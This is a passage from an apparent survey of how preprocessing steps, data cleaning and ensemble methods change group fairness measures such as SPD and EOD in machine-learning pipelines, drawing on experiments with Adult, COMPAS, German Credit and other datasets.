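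Yang and colleagues observed a higher false positive rate alongside women's smaller share, but they give no figure for the rate. They also examined a filter that ProPublica journalists used on the COMPAS data. The filter drops defendants who were screened for risk more than 30 days before or after their arrest, along with some other doubtful records. Among defendants with high risk scores, it removed 18.5% of men and 16.7% of women. When Biswas and Rajan ran a COMPAS pipeline with and without this filter, the predictions barely changed.

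*FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) compared deleting incomplete rows in the Adult data with two ways of filling the gaps. One inserts the column's most common value, and the other uses Datawig, a library that trains a neural network to predict each missing entry from the other columns. About 7% of the rows had gaps, and the country of birth was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Over 530 runs, keeping the incomplete rows and filling them with Datawig did not significantly affect disparate impact, which is the approval rate of one group divided by that of the other. Inserting the most common value gave about the same accuracy as Datawig, probably because one value dominates each of the columns with gaps.

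Schelter and colleagues still argue against deleting incomplete rows, because a real program also has to make decisions about people with incomplete forms. The models classified the filled-in rows more accurately than the complete ones, partly because low incomes are easier to predict and only 14% of the people with incomplete rows had high incomes, compared with 24% of the others.

Deleting rows with missing values seems to be a minor problem in Adult, where few rows have them. Other researchers have published studies specifically on missing data, including experiments that remove far more values.

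### Resampling

Resampling changes how many rows of each kind the training algorithm receives. Programmers often do it when one outcome is rare, since a model can otherwise score well by always predicting the common one. Valentim and colleagues tested undersampling, which deletes rows at random from the larger classes until all classes are the same size. They balanced the data by outcome, by group, or by both together. They trained decision trees and random forests on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and on German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, and repeated every configuration with 30 random seeds.

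Balancing by outcome was often the worst choice for fairness, and sometimes worse than no resampling. In the Adult dataset, this is because the method keeps all 7,841 people with high incomes but only about 32% of the people with low incomes. Although the method doesn't take sex into account, removing most of the men and women with low incomes raises the rate of high incomes by more percentage points for men than for women.

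| | All rows | Balanced by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High incomes among women | 10.9% | 27.9% |
| High incomes among men | 30.6% | 58.1% |
| Women's rate minus men's | −0.196 | −0.302 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The data become less fair when measured by subtraction but fairer when measured by division. Valentim and colleagues found the same disagreement in the predictions. On Adult, balancing by outcome ranked last of the four options by SPD but second by disparate impact. Whether a paper recommends this step could therefore depend on which measure it reports.

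Balancing by both outcome and group makes the training data perfectly fair by either measure, because every combination has the same number of people. But the models trained on these data still favoured men. On Adult, the SPD of their predictions was about the same as after balancing by group alone or not resampling. Valentim and colleagues attribute this to other columns associated with sex. The method also discards most of the data. It would leave 4,716 of the 32,561 people in the whole Adult training file and 172 of the 700 in the German Credit training set.

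The Adult result is a problem for the common remedy of rebalancing training data across social groups, because it shows that equal numbers are not enough if other columns still carry information about sex. *FairMask* (2021) describes one such method, Fair-SMOTE, which is based on the conjecture that models are unfair when the data do not represent all groups equally. The poor results that Biswas and Rajan found for resampling don't count directly against this method, because ordinary resampling uses only the outcome.

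### Adding, removing and encoding columns

Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that adding features improved fairness by 38% on average and also raised accuracy. Adding more rows of data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the features were insufficient.

Suppose the loan program's spreadsheet has no savings column, and some women with short careers are good risks because they have high savings. The model rejects these women along with everyone else who has a short career. Another 10,000 rows would strengthen the evidence that short careers predict default, but a savings column would let the model distinguish the women who are good risks. Khani and Liang's calculation suggests the same, since the difference in errors they derive from a noisy or missing feature remains even with unlimited data.

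Biswas and Rajan's finding that feature selection often increases unfairness fits this pattern. Researchers retested the finding on altered data in 2026. Selection functions such as SelectKBest rank columns by their association with the outcome across all rows, so a column that is informative mainly for a small group can rank low and be dropped.

The protected attribute itself is an exception. When Valentim and colleagues removed it, predictions became fairer on all three of their measures in nearly every configuration, and accuracy hardly fell. Predictions became less fair only in some configurations where they had first balanced the data by both outcome and group. They suspect the model then relies more on columns associated with the attribute, but they did not inspect the trees to check. Even without the column for sex, none of their Adult models reached a disparate impact of 0.8, the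 minimum that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

Custom features, which programmers compute from existing columns, can make a model fairer or less fair. A ratio of debt to income could help a model approve applicants who would repay a loan but whom it would otherwise reject. A column for "years since the last career break" could indicate which applicants are mothers. The effect depends on the particular feature, so nobody can predict it from the type of preprocessing step alone.

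The evidence on encoding is weaker. Biswas and Rajan conclude that programmers should choose an encoder to suit the classifier, which fits the earlier example where integer codes caused problems for a straight-line model but not for a tree. Valentim and colleagues compared integer codes with separate columns of zeros and ones, and found mostly negligible differences on Adult. But they tested only trees and forests, which integer codes should affect least. They also deleted incomplete rows from the integer version of Adult but not from the other, so encoding wasn't the only difference between the two. Their paper contradicts itself on German Credit, reporting in the results that separate columns tended to be fairer but recommending integer codes in the discussion.

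### Scaling

Biswas and Rajan found scaling fair in most pipelines, which is unsurprising because it removes no one from the data. But some models can fail without it. Schelter and colleagues tested scaling on records from the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which cover 118 firefighters who took promotion exams. Scaling made no difference to decision trees, which only compare values with cut-offs. Without scaling, logistic regression often failed to learn a usable rule, and its accuracy could fall below 50%.

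A model that fails by rejecting every applicant can look fair, because its SPD, EOD and AOD are all zero. Anyone who tests a preprocessing step for fairness therefore has to report accuracy as well. The firefighter test set is also very small, with only about 24 people (20% of 118).

### Anonymising the data

Organisations often anonymise personal data before giving them to analysts. A common standard, k-anonymity, requires every record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. To meet it, a program replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 34 with "30 to 39", and deletes records that still match too few others. Two stricter standards add conditions on each set of matching records. The first, ℓ-diversity, requires the set to contain several different outcomes. The second, t-closeness, requires its mix of outcomes to be close to the mix in the whole dataset.

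In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) trained models on original and anonymised versions of Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, a newer US census dataset. They repeated every experiment 40 times and mainly used XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

On Adult, with k = 100, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8, and the difference in their rates of favourable predictions from 0.38 to almost 0.68. A difference of 0.8 could mean, for example, that the model recognises 90% of high-earning men and 10% of high-earning women. The increases by race on Adult were slight. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group measures got worse for both sex and race. (The abstract speaks of a deterioration of up to "four orders of magnitude",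 which would be a factor of 10,000. The results describe an approximately four-fold increase.)

Some measures of individual fairness improved at the same time, because anonymisation makes records similar by design. If 100 applicants have identical records after anonymisation, the model gives them the same answer, even if the applicants themselves are very different. Arcolezi and colleagues warn against presenting this as a real gain in fairness.

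The pattern held for random forests, neural networks and another tree-based algorithm, and with 10% to 100% of the data. The stable gap across data sizes is consistent with Zhang and Harman's result that more rows do not help. But the experiment does not separate the effect of broader categories from the effect of deleted rows, because a program allowed to delete more outliers can keep its categories finer. When Arcolezi and colleagues varied the deletion limit from 10% to 50% of rows, the group measures moved in both directions.

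The set-up was also deliberately severe, treating every column except the outcome as something that could identify a person. A real data owner might coarsen only age, postcode and a few others. The paper recommends a moderate setting such as k = 10.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the program

A programmer might hope to add up the effects of individual steps. In the German Credit example, the two transformers together move SPD from −0.117 to 0.005, a change of 0.122. If the programmer removes SelectKBest first, SelectKBest accounts for 0.025 of this change and the other transformer for the remaining 0.097.

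Removing the two transformers in the opposite order could divide the total differently. If a pipeline with SelectKBest alone had an SPD of −0.067, for example, SelectKBest would account for 0.050 and the other transformer for 0.072. If the programmer instead removed each step separately from the full pipeline, as Biswas and Rajan do, the two effects would be 0.025 and 0.072, for a total of only 0.097. The missing 0.025 comes from the interaction between the steps, which no test of a single step can reveal. The effects are certain to add up to the total only if the programmer removes steps one after another without putting any back.

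To repair a pipeline in which an early step favoured one group, Biswas and Rajan looked for a later step that favoured the other, so that the two effects would cancel. This lets a programmer keep a step that the program needs, such as one that handles missing values, and adjust a more flexible one later in the pipeline.

A later step that cancels an earlier step's effect on a fairness measure can help different people from those the earlier step harmed. Suppose the test data contain 50 qualified and 100 unqualified women. The earlier step makes the model reject five of the qualified women, and the later one makes it approve five of the unqualified women. SPD returns to its old value, but the women's true positive rate is still 0.10 lower, and so is EOD if nothing has changed for men. A programmer would have to check several measures, using data that played no part in choosing the later step,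 because with enough candidates for that step, one will cancel the earlier effect by chance.

The effect of a preprocessing step also depends on when it runs, so an experiment measures that effect only for the order of steps it tested. For example, duplicating rows from a small group has no effect if the program then deletes all duplicate rows, but the extra rows reach the training algorithm if the program deletes duplicates first.

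Whether a preprocessing step appears to harm fairness also depends on the classifier. When Valentim and colleagues balanced the Adult data by outcome, decision trees' predictions tended to be fairer than the training data, while random forests' predictions tended to be less fair. Arcolezi and colleagues found much closer agreement between classifiers, perhaps because heavy anonymisation leaves so little detail that they all learn similar rules.

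Biswas and Rajan found that the effect of a preprocessing step varied more from run to run when the dataset was small. Part of the variation may come from poorly chosen hyperparameters. Schelter and colleagues ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit with logistic regression and decision trees, some with default hyperparameters and some with tuned ones. In many cases the tuned models were both more accurate and less variable in their fairness. Valentim and colleagues used default values for most hyperparameters, and Arcolezi and colleagues used them for all, so some of the effects they report might be smaller in a tuned program.

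Using the test data too early is another source of error. Schelter and colleagues inspected the code of a widely used comparison of methods for reducing bias and found that it chose hyperparameters by their results on the test data and handled missing values before setting the test data aside. Their tool, FairPrep, first splits the data into three portions. It computes the averages for filling in missing values and the ranges for scaling from the training portion only, lets the user choose a model on the second portion, and applies the chosen model once to the third. It can also report results separately for people whose records had missing values.

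### Tools that follow each group through a program

Rerunning a pipeline to test each step takes time, and the programmer has to suspect a step before testing it. Some tools instead report how the make-up of the data changes during a single run. Yang and colleagues built one called fair-DAGs, which reads a Python script and draws a graph of its operations and the data flow between them. It records each group's share of the data and rate of positive outcomes after each operation. The programmer only has to name the outcome and the protected attributes.

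Its successor, mlinspect, comes from Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*. They illustrate it with a program that predicts which patients are at risk of serious complications, and that should work equally well across ages and races. The program goes through several operations that could upset the balance between groups:

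- It joins a table of patients to a table of medical histories, and loses anyone who appears in only one.
- It drops the column for age group, so that nobody can compare age groups later on.
- It keeps only patients from certain counties, whose populations may differ in age.
- It fills gaps in the column for race with the most common race.

mlinspect handles the dropped column by recording each row's age group before the column disappears and carrying that record through all later operations. It counts the groups after each operation. The programmer can add a check called NoBiasIntroducedFor, which raises an alert if an operation changes a group's share by more than a set threshold. In the earlier example where row deletion cut group B's share from 20% to 14.3%, the check would flag the deletion with a threshold of five percentage points.

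The checks add a fixed amount of running time per row. In tests with up to a million rows, most of the added time went to intercepting the operations, and little to the counting. The prototype handled common operations from two popular libraries, but did not yet support programs with loops, branches or custom functions. Programmers also had to choose the threshold themselves.

*Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (2022), a later paper on mlinspect, calls the problems mlinspect checks for "data distribution bugs". They overlap only partly with fairness bugs. The COMPAS filter removed slightly different shares of men and women but barely affected predictions, so an alert about it would have been a false alarm. Balancing the Adult data by both outcome and group raises women's share from 33% to 50%, which would trigger an alert at most thresholds, yet the predictions had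 about the same SPD as without resampling. Feature selection and scaling delete no rows, so the size of each group stays the same even if the predictions change.

Measures of fairness in the data can mislead even more when a step rewrites the outcomes. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) tested four methods that alter or reweight training data to reduce bias, using a different tool also called FairPrep. One method, learned fair representations, replaced the German Credit data with a version in which all 1,000 people were good risks. This reduced the difference between the groups to zero but made the data useless for telling good risks from bad. In the COMPAS data, the same method cut the number of positive outcomes from 2,795 to 161. Reweighing also reduced the difference to zero, but it changes only how much influence each record has in training,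 so every outcome stayed the same.

Newer tools return to comparing predictions and automate the work. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes software that rewrites a pipeline to answer what-if questions, such as how the results would change if the program handled its data differently. *mlwhatif* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues) presents one such tool, meant to spare data scientists from writing each variant by hand.

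Someone still has to decide which variants to try. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends starting from the unfair result, listing the choices that could plausibly have caused it, and testing an alternative to each. The paper's examples include choices outside preprocessing, such as what the model should predict. A programmer makes that choice before writing any of the steps that mlinspect can track.

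## Experiments that add missing values and errors to the data

Deleting incomplete rows barely changed the Adult data, but only 7% of its rows have missing values, and nobody knows the true values. Researchers can avoid both problems by adding missing values and errors themselves. They start with a complete dataset, blank out or corrupt some entries by a known rule, and repair the data in several ways. They then train a model on each repaired version and compare how the models treat different groups.

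Researchers who remove values from a dataset still have the originals, so they can train a model on the undamaged data and see what a perfect repair would have achieved. But they invented the rule for which values to remove, so the results apply to a real program only if its data go missing in a similar way.

### Filling invented blanks in seven datasets

Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, ran 29,736 pipelines of this kind. They combined 15 ways of handling missing values with six types of model, on seven datasets about lending, hiring, marketing, education and health. They removed values from 30% of the training data and 30% of the test data, in columns that mattered for the prediction and that people might leave blank. For a diabetes dataset, their rules for removing values included the following:

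| Kind of missingness | Rule for the column "family history of diabetes" |
|---|---|
| Completely at random | Everyone has the same chance of a blank |
| At random | Blank for 20% of women and 10% of men |
| Not at random | Blank for 25% of people with a family history and 5% of people without one |

With almost every filling method, the model's EOD stayed close to that of the model trained on undamaged data, whichever rule was used to damage the data. This held whether the original difference between groups was near zero, about 0.1 (income predictions from recent census data) or about 0.2 (Bank Marketing). The exception was BoostClean, which chooses repairs as it trains the model. It halved the difference on Bank Marketing and nearly removed it on the income data, but slightly widened it on two other datasets. On the income data, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to rare outcomes,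 was also 0.08 lower than with the other methods.

Some of the theory relies on how much more accurately a method fills in one group's missing values than another's, but in the experiments this difference was a poor guide to EOD. On German Credit, five methods differed widely in how well they reproduced each group's values, but all five models had an EOD of about −0.02. On the diabetes data, four methods filled in both groups' values about equally accurately, yet the models' EODs ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. This is probably because a model can rely on other columns when one is filled in badly. In the diabetes data, replacing every missing categorical value with a placeholder recovered none of the original answers, but the resulting model was about as accurate as models whose filling method recovered nearly all of them.

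Deleting the damaged rows reduced accuracy, especially on small datasets. On the diabetes data, F1 fell by as much as 0.1. But deletion made predictions fairer on Bank Marketing when values were missing at random or missing not at random. Arif Khan and colleagues attribute this to their rules for removing values, which assume that people from disadvantaged groups withhold information that could hurt their chances. Deletion then removes many of the group's unfavorable rows. If they had assumed that the group's strongest candidates left fields blank, deletion could have made predictions less fair.

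### Repairing errors that are already in the data

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, applied common automatic repairs to errors already in five datasets, rather than adding their own, and trained 26,400 models. The errors were therefore real, but the researchers couldn't check whether a repair restored the correct value.

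The researchers first checked whose records contained errors. Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. Outliers and suspected wrong labels showed no such pattern. The methods used to detect them flagged up to 51% of a group's records, so many flagged records were probably correct.

The baseline program for missing values deleted incomplete rows from the training data and filled in blanks only in the test data, so the experiment compares filling in missing training values with deleting incomplete rows. The researchers trained 100 models for each combination of dataset, model type and repair, five on each of 20 random splits of the data.

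Besides EOD and SPD, the experiments used predictive parity, which compares the share of approved applicants in each group who are qualified. In the loan example from the first section, 80 of the 90 approved men (0.889) and 30 of the 35 approved women (0.857) were qualified, so that program comes close to predictive parity even though its EOD is −0.20.

The table shows how often filling in missing values made predictions significantly fairer or less fair than deletion did. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference.

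| Measure | Groups by one attribute: less fair / fairer | Groups by two attributes: less fair / fairer |
|---|---|---|
| EOD | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 27.8% |
| SPD | 36.1% / 24.1% | 38.9% / 22.2% |
| Predictive parity | 22.2% / 30.6% | 5.6% / 51.9% |

The second column of results compares, for example, Black women with white men and excludes everyone else. It also excludes a credit dataset that records age but no second protected attribute. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore come from the different data rather than from how groups are defined.

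These percentages count only the direction of each significant change, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The five models trained on each split are also tested on the same people, so their scores are not independent, which can make small differences look significant.

Replacing outliers with a typical value had clearer effects. It lowered accuracy in nearly half the comparisons, worsened EOD in 48.7% of them and improved EOD in 3.7%. Outliers are often genuine values. For example, an applicant with exceptionally high savings loses that advantage if the program replaces the figure with the average.

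Guha and colleagues tried to repair labels by using the cleanlab library to find outcomes that looked wrong, then flipping them in the training data. This improved EOD in 81% of comparisons and accuracy in over 60%, but worsened SPD in more than 75%. Predictive parity worsened more often than it improved. The test labels may contain the same mistakes, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the flipped labels were right.

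The method used to fill missing values also affected fairness. Among the configurations in which filling improved fairness, 35 marked missing categories with a placeholder and 18 used another method. In the census data, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them, and a placeholder lets the model learn this. Feng and colleagues similarly found that adding columns to mark the blanks consistently gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Both results fit the theoretical point that ordinary filling removes the information about which fields were blank.

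Guha and colleagues also examined 60 combinations of dataset, protected attribute, type of error and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one repair did not make predictions less fair, but only 17 had a repair that improved both fairness and accuracy. CleanML, the benchmark they had extended, had a bug that sometimes attached scores to the wrong repair method. They found and fixed it before reporting their results.

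### Whether deleting rows is less fair than filling them

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue against deleting rows with missing values. In Adult, COMPAS and the Titanic data, they found that these rows were usually "fairer" than the rest, meaning their SPD was closer to zero. Arif Khan and colleagues object that only a model's decisions can be fair or unfair, not rows of data. They still take the finding as a sign that deletion can make a model less fair.

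Bhatti and colleagues found in their own tests that deletion was fairest on average. They summarise a 2021 version of the Martínez-Plumed study (cited as Fernando et al.) as showing that filling in missing values produces less fair but more accurate models. People therefore cite the same line of research on both sides of the dispute.

We can conclude little from the "fairer" rows, as the counts for the Adult training file show. Valentim and colleagues' figures before and after deletion imply the following counts.

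| | Rows with missing values | Complete rows |
|---|---|---|
| High incomes among women | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| High incomes among men | 18.9% | 31.4% |
| Women's rate minus men's | −0.121 | −0.200 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The incomplete rows look fairer by subtraction because high incomes are rarer among them. By division, there is no difference.

The choice of fairness measure is the best-supported general explanation for the disagreement. In Guha and colleagues' experiment, filling in missing values worsened EOD more often than it improved it, while the opposite was true for predictive parity. The models and data were the same, so only the measure can explain the reversal.

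Arif Khan and colleagues varied the kind of missingness on the same datasets and found only weak evidence that data missing at random, or not at random, led to less fair models than data missing completely at random. This standard three-way classification doesn't capture whether the people with missing values were mostly good or bad risks, which can determine whether deleting their records helps or harms a group.

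The choice of classifier seems to matter least. Across all the types of error that Guha and colleagues repaired, cleaning made predictions less fair in 25% to 32% of comparisons and fairer in 14% to 16%, depending on which of three training algorithms they used. Arif Khan and colleagues' main results can't confirm this, because they cover only the most accurate type of model for each dataset.

Researchers disagree partly because they compare filling with different things. On Bank Marketing, the model had an EOD of about 0.2 on undamaged data, and filling preserved it, while deletion could reduce it. A researcher could accurately report that filling did no harm compared with the undamaged data, or that it was less fair than deletion. Deletion also tends to reduce accuracy, and a less accurate model can have an EOD closer to zero just because it recognises fewer qualified people in every group.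 Researchers could rule this out by reporting each group's true positive rate separately.

### Searching for the most harmful errors

A researcher who invents a few rules for damaging the data may miss the one that would break the program. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a tool that searches for that rule. The user chooses a type of error, a limit on the share of rows it may affect, and a measure to worsen, such as accuracy or EOD. The user can also exclude patterns that could not occur in practice.

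1. SAVAGE starts with patterns that depend on one column, for example errors that affect only people in a certain age range.
2. For each pattern, it tries different ranges and error rates, using earlier results to choose the next ones to try. Each time, it corrupts the training data, reruns the whole program and scores the new model on test data.
3. It keeps the few most harmful patterns and extends each of them with another column, such as sex.
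4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the damage stops growing or the patterns reach a maximum length.

On the diabetes data, the search found that F1 fell most when values were missing for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. Deleting values in this pattern from at most 10% of rows lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.81, while the hand-written rules from *Still More Shades of Null* lowered it only to 0.88. With a limit of 30%, F1 fell to 0.36 with the search's pattern and 0.87 with the hand-written rules. The hand-written rules did not let missingness depend on the outcome the model predicts.

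Zhu and colleagues report accuracy for most of their tests of cleaning methods, and their fairness results concern methods meant to reduce bias. On a three-column version of Adult, SAVAGE either flipped labels or excluded people, within a limit of 10%, to maximize the absolute EOD of a logistic regression.

| Method | Wrong labels: EOD / F1 | Excluded people: EOD / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.38 |
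| Reweighing | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.33 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| A method designed for that type of error | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.35 |

Reweighing made the difference between groups larger. It calculates its weights from the recorded outcomes, so systematic errors in those outcomes can lead it to favour the wrong people. Learned fair representations achieved an EOD near zero, but the model identified almost no high earners, so the result is worthless. The plain model had an F1 of 0.555 before the corruption, but the paper doesn't give its EOD at that point, so it is unclear how much of the 0.22 EOD the errors caused.

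The worst case may never happen in practice. Zhu and colleagues reply that the user sets the limits and can check whether each pattern is realistic, then rerun the search without those that are not. In an analysis of 398 public census tables, they could also predict with high accuracy which entries were missing in 91% of the columns with missing values. This is good evidence that values in real data seldom go missing completely at random, but not that they go missing in the most harmful way.

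In their own tests, the most harmful patterns seem to be rare. Using data about employee resignations, they tested all 5,619 sets of columns on which the missing values could depend, and tuned the pattern for each set to do as much damage as possible. They measured the damage by AUC, a score of how well a model ranks people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Only 16 of the sets lowered AUC by 0.24 or more, and 4,885 lowered it by less than 0.08. A hospital could use a search like this to learn which fault to look for, such as forms that lose answers from patients with diabetes, but it would still have to check whether its own forms have that fault.

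### Changing protected attributes after training

Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024), in *FairPipes*, leave the training data alone and alter the test data. Their tool trains a model, scores it, changes a protected attribute in the test data, and scores the same model again. It doesn't search for the worst change, but applies four fixed ones:

- It shuffles the attribute among a randomly chosen share of the people.
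- It gives a share of them a value the model has never seen, such as "null".
- It gives everyone the same value.
- It reassigns the values so that each is about equally common.

The experiments comprised 53,900 runs of seven types of model on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, with default and tuned hyperparameters. The added missing values and errors affected decision trees and perceptrons (simple neural networks) most. They hardly affected support vector machines, which look for the widest margin between two classes. Tuning made the decision trees more stable, probably because the tuned trees were smaller. One tuned tree for COMPAS was only two questions deep, so most columns could not affect its predictions.

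A model that rejects everyone is perfectly stable, so stability is not the same as fairness. Support vector machines can fail on unscaled data by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. This could explain some of the stability Molinier and colleagues saw, because they did not scale the Adult or German Credit data.

The opposite error is also possible, because changing the recorded group changes whom the tester counts in each group. If a tester shuffled the entries for sex among all 350 applicants in the loan example and then compared the new groups, both approval rates would be about 0.36 and SPD would be near zero, even if no applicant's decision had changed. Counting changed predictions, as Biswas and Rajan do, avoids this error. FairPipes is useful for choosing a model that tolerates changes in its inputs, but it can't show which preprocessing step made a model unfair.

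### The order of cleaning steps

A program that repairs several kinds of error also has to choose the order of the repairs. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (Tae, Roh and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a table of six rows. One of the three rows for men shows a high income, but the other two are the same person entered twice. Two of the three rows for women show high incomes, and one of those two gives an age of 300.

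Suppose the program first reweighs the data so that high incomes are equally common in both groups. It has to raise the weight of the high-income man from 1 to 4, which makes the high-income share 4/6 for men, equal to the 2/3 for women. If it then merges the duplicates into one row with a weight of 1, the men's share rises to 4/5. If it also removes the woman with the impossible age, the women's share falls to 1/2. The groups are no longer balanced, although each step worked as intended. Adding the duplicates' weights together when merging them would keep the men's share at 4/6, but removing the woman would still lower the women's share.

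Tae and colleagues tested the order on the Adult and German Credit datasets after adding duplicates and deliberately misleading examples. They measured fairness by disparate impact, which equals 1 when groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate.

| Treatment | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning or reweighing | 0.048 | 0.650 |
| Reweighing only | 0.400 | 1.005 |
| Reweighing, then removing misleading examples and duplicates | 0.375 | 0.831 |
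| Removing misleading examples and duplicates, then reweighing | 0.684 | 0.874 |

On the Adult dataset, moving reweighing from the first step to the last raised the ratio from 0.375 to 0.684, while accuracy fell only from 0.786 to 0.780. Tae and colleagues therefore built MLClean, a tool that always reweighs last. MLClean gave the same scores as running the steps separately in that order and took less than half the time.

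The difference on German Credit is much smaller. Reweighing alone gave the fairest result there but was less accurate than either full sequence. The paper reports one figure for each treatment, without the variation between runs, so the German Credit difference could be due to chance. It also tests only two of the six possible orders of the three steps.

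## Experiments that compare training algorithms on the same data

To find out whether the loan program's training algorithm affects fairness, a tester keeps the rows, the preprocessing and the train-test split the same, changes the algorithm, and compares the gaps between groups. If EOD moves from −0.20 with logistic regression to −0.12 with a random forest, the change of algorithm caused the difference, at least on that split.

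The comparison means little unless the two models are about equally accurate, since a model that approves hardly anyone can look fair.

Each algorithm also needs its own tuning. Suppose logistic regression has an EOD of −0.10 and a decision tree has one of −0.18, both with the library's default hyperparameters. If limiting the tree's depth brings its EOD to −0.08, the first comparison reflected a poor default depth and isn't evidence about trees in general. A careful tester tries the same number of configurations for each algorithm, picks the most accurate of each without using the test data, and compares only those, but most published comparisons are not done this way.

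### Bagging, boosting, voting and stacking

Many programs use an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, compared 168 ensembles on the Titanic, Adult, Bank Marketing and German Credit data. They took 121 of them from popular programs on Kaggle and used scikit-learn's default models where Kaggle had too few. The ensembles were of four types:

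- **Bagging** trains many trees independently on random samples of the rows and averages them. Random forests work this way. Extra trees are similar, but choose the cut-off for each split at random.
- **Boosting**, the method behind XGBoost, trains trees in sequence. AdaBoost gives the people misclassified so far more weight, while gradient boosting and XGBoost fit each new tree to the remaining error.
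- **Voting** combines different kinds of model, such as a tree and a logistic regression.
- **Stacking** also combines different kinds, but trains a further model to decide how much each one counts.

Gohar and colleagues applied the same preprocessing to every ensemble and ran each experiment ten times. They did not tune the ensembles, which kept either their original Kaggle settings or the library's defaults. The table gives the median EOD.

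| Ensemble | Titanic | Adult | Bank Marketing | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | −0.77 | −0.15 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Gradient boosting | −0.57 | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| XGBoost | −0.50 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Random forest | −0.58 | −0.13 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Extra trees | −0.75 | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Voting | −0.51 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Stacking | −0.63 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
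| *Range of accuracy* | 0.81–0.83 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.70–0.73 |

Negative values mean the model missed more of the men who survived the Titanic, or more of the women with high incomes or good credit. Positive values mean it missed more of the older bank customers who took out a deposit. On the Titanic data, ensembles with almost the same accuracy differ in EOD by up to 0.27. On Adult, XGBoost and AdaBoost differ by 0.07, well above the standard deviation between runs (less than 0.02). The differences on German Credit are small, and its results varied more from run to run.

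Gohar and colleagues conclude that XGBoost offers the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, while AdaBoost usually ranked last. AdaBoost's poor ranking seems to come from its default tree depth, which is one, compared with three in gradient boosting and six in XGBoost. When they set the depth to six for both AdaBoost and gradient boosting, AdaBoost was significantly fairer on every dataset except German Credit, where they found no significant difference.

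They attribute the effect of depth to how few columns a shallow tree can use. Sex is the most informative column in the Titanic data, so a tree with only one or two levels splits on sex first and can use few other columns. One Kaggle program limited XGBoost to a depth of two and was much less fair than the other XGBoost programs for the same data.

Some of their other recommendations lower accuracy. One voting ensemble for the Adult data had an SPD of −0.14 when it averaged its members' predicted probabilities and −0.07 when each member cast one vote. Averaging was less fair because a single decision tree always predicted a probability of 0 or 1 and so dominated the average. But F1 was 0.56 with averaging and 0.44 with voting, so the fairer version was much worse at identifying high earners. Adding a second layer to the stacking ensembles improved SPD by 31.8% but lowered accuracy by 6.5%,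 a drop larger than the range of accuracy in the Titanic, Adult or German Credit column.

### How fair models can form an unfair ensemble

One popular voting ensemble for German Credit had nine members and an SPD of −0.203. When Gohar and colleagues dropped XGBoost and a similar boosting model, SPD improved to −0.148, even though both models were fair on their own.

An ensemble can have a nonzero EOD even when each of its models has an EOD of zero. Suppose three models decide on loans by majority vote, and each approves 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 80% of those in group B. In A, the models make their mistakes independently, so the majority approves a qualified applicant 89.6% of the time. In B, all three models reject the same qualified applicants, so the majority still approves only 80%. The ensemble has an EOD of −0.096 because voting corrects mistakes only in group A.

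In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this mechanism in neural networks. They trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points, averaged their predictions, and compared the result with a typical single copy on 15 tasks using photographs of faces and chest X-rays. Averaging improved performance on every task. It widened the gap between groups in true positive rates on nine tasks, narrowed it on four and left it unchanged on two, although many of these changes were tiny. In the clearest case, predicting from a photograph whether someone is at least 40, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points and the gap between men and women in true positive rates grew by 1.7 points. Differences between groups in how much the copies disagreed could explain which groups gained most.

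### Whether more complex models have smaller gaps

Depth also mattered when Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) trained boosted trees on the Adult data for *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*. They varied the depth from 1 to 8 and the number of boosting rounds from 1 to 500. As the models grew, the differences between groups in true positive rate, true negative rate and AUC generally shrank. Accuracy tended to rise at the same time, so the smaller gaps did not come from weaker models. Only the largest models lost some AUC.

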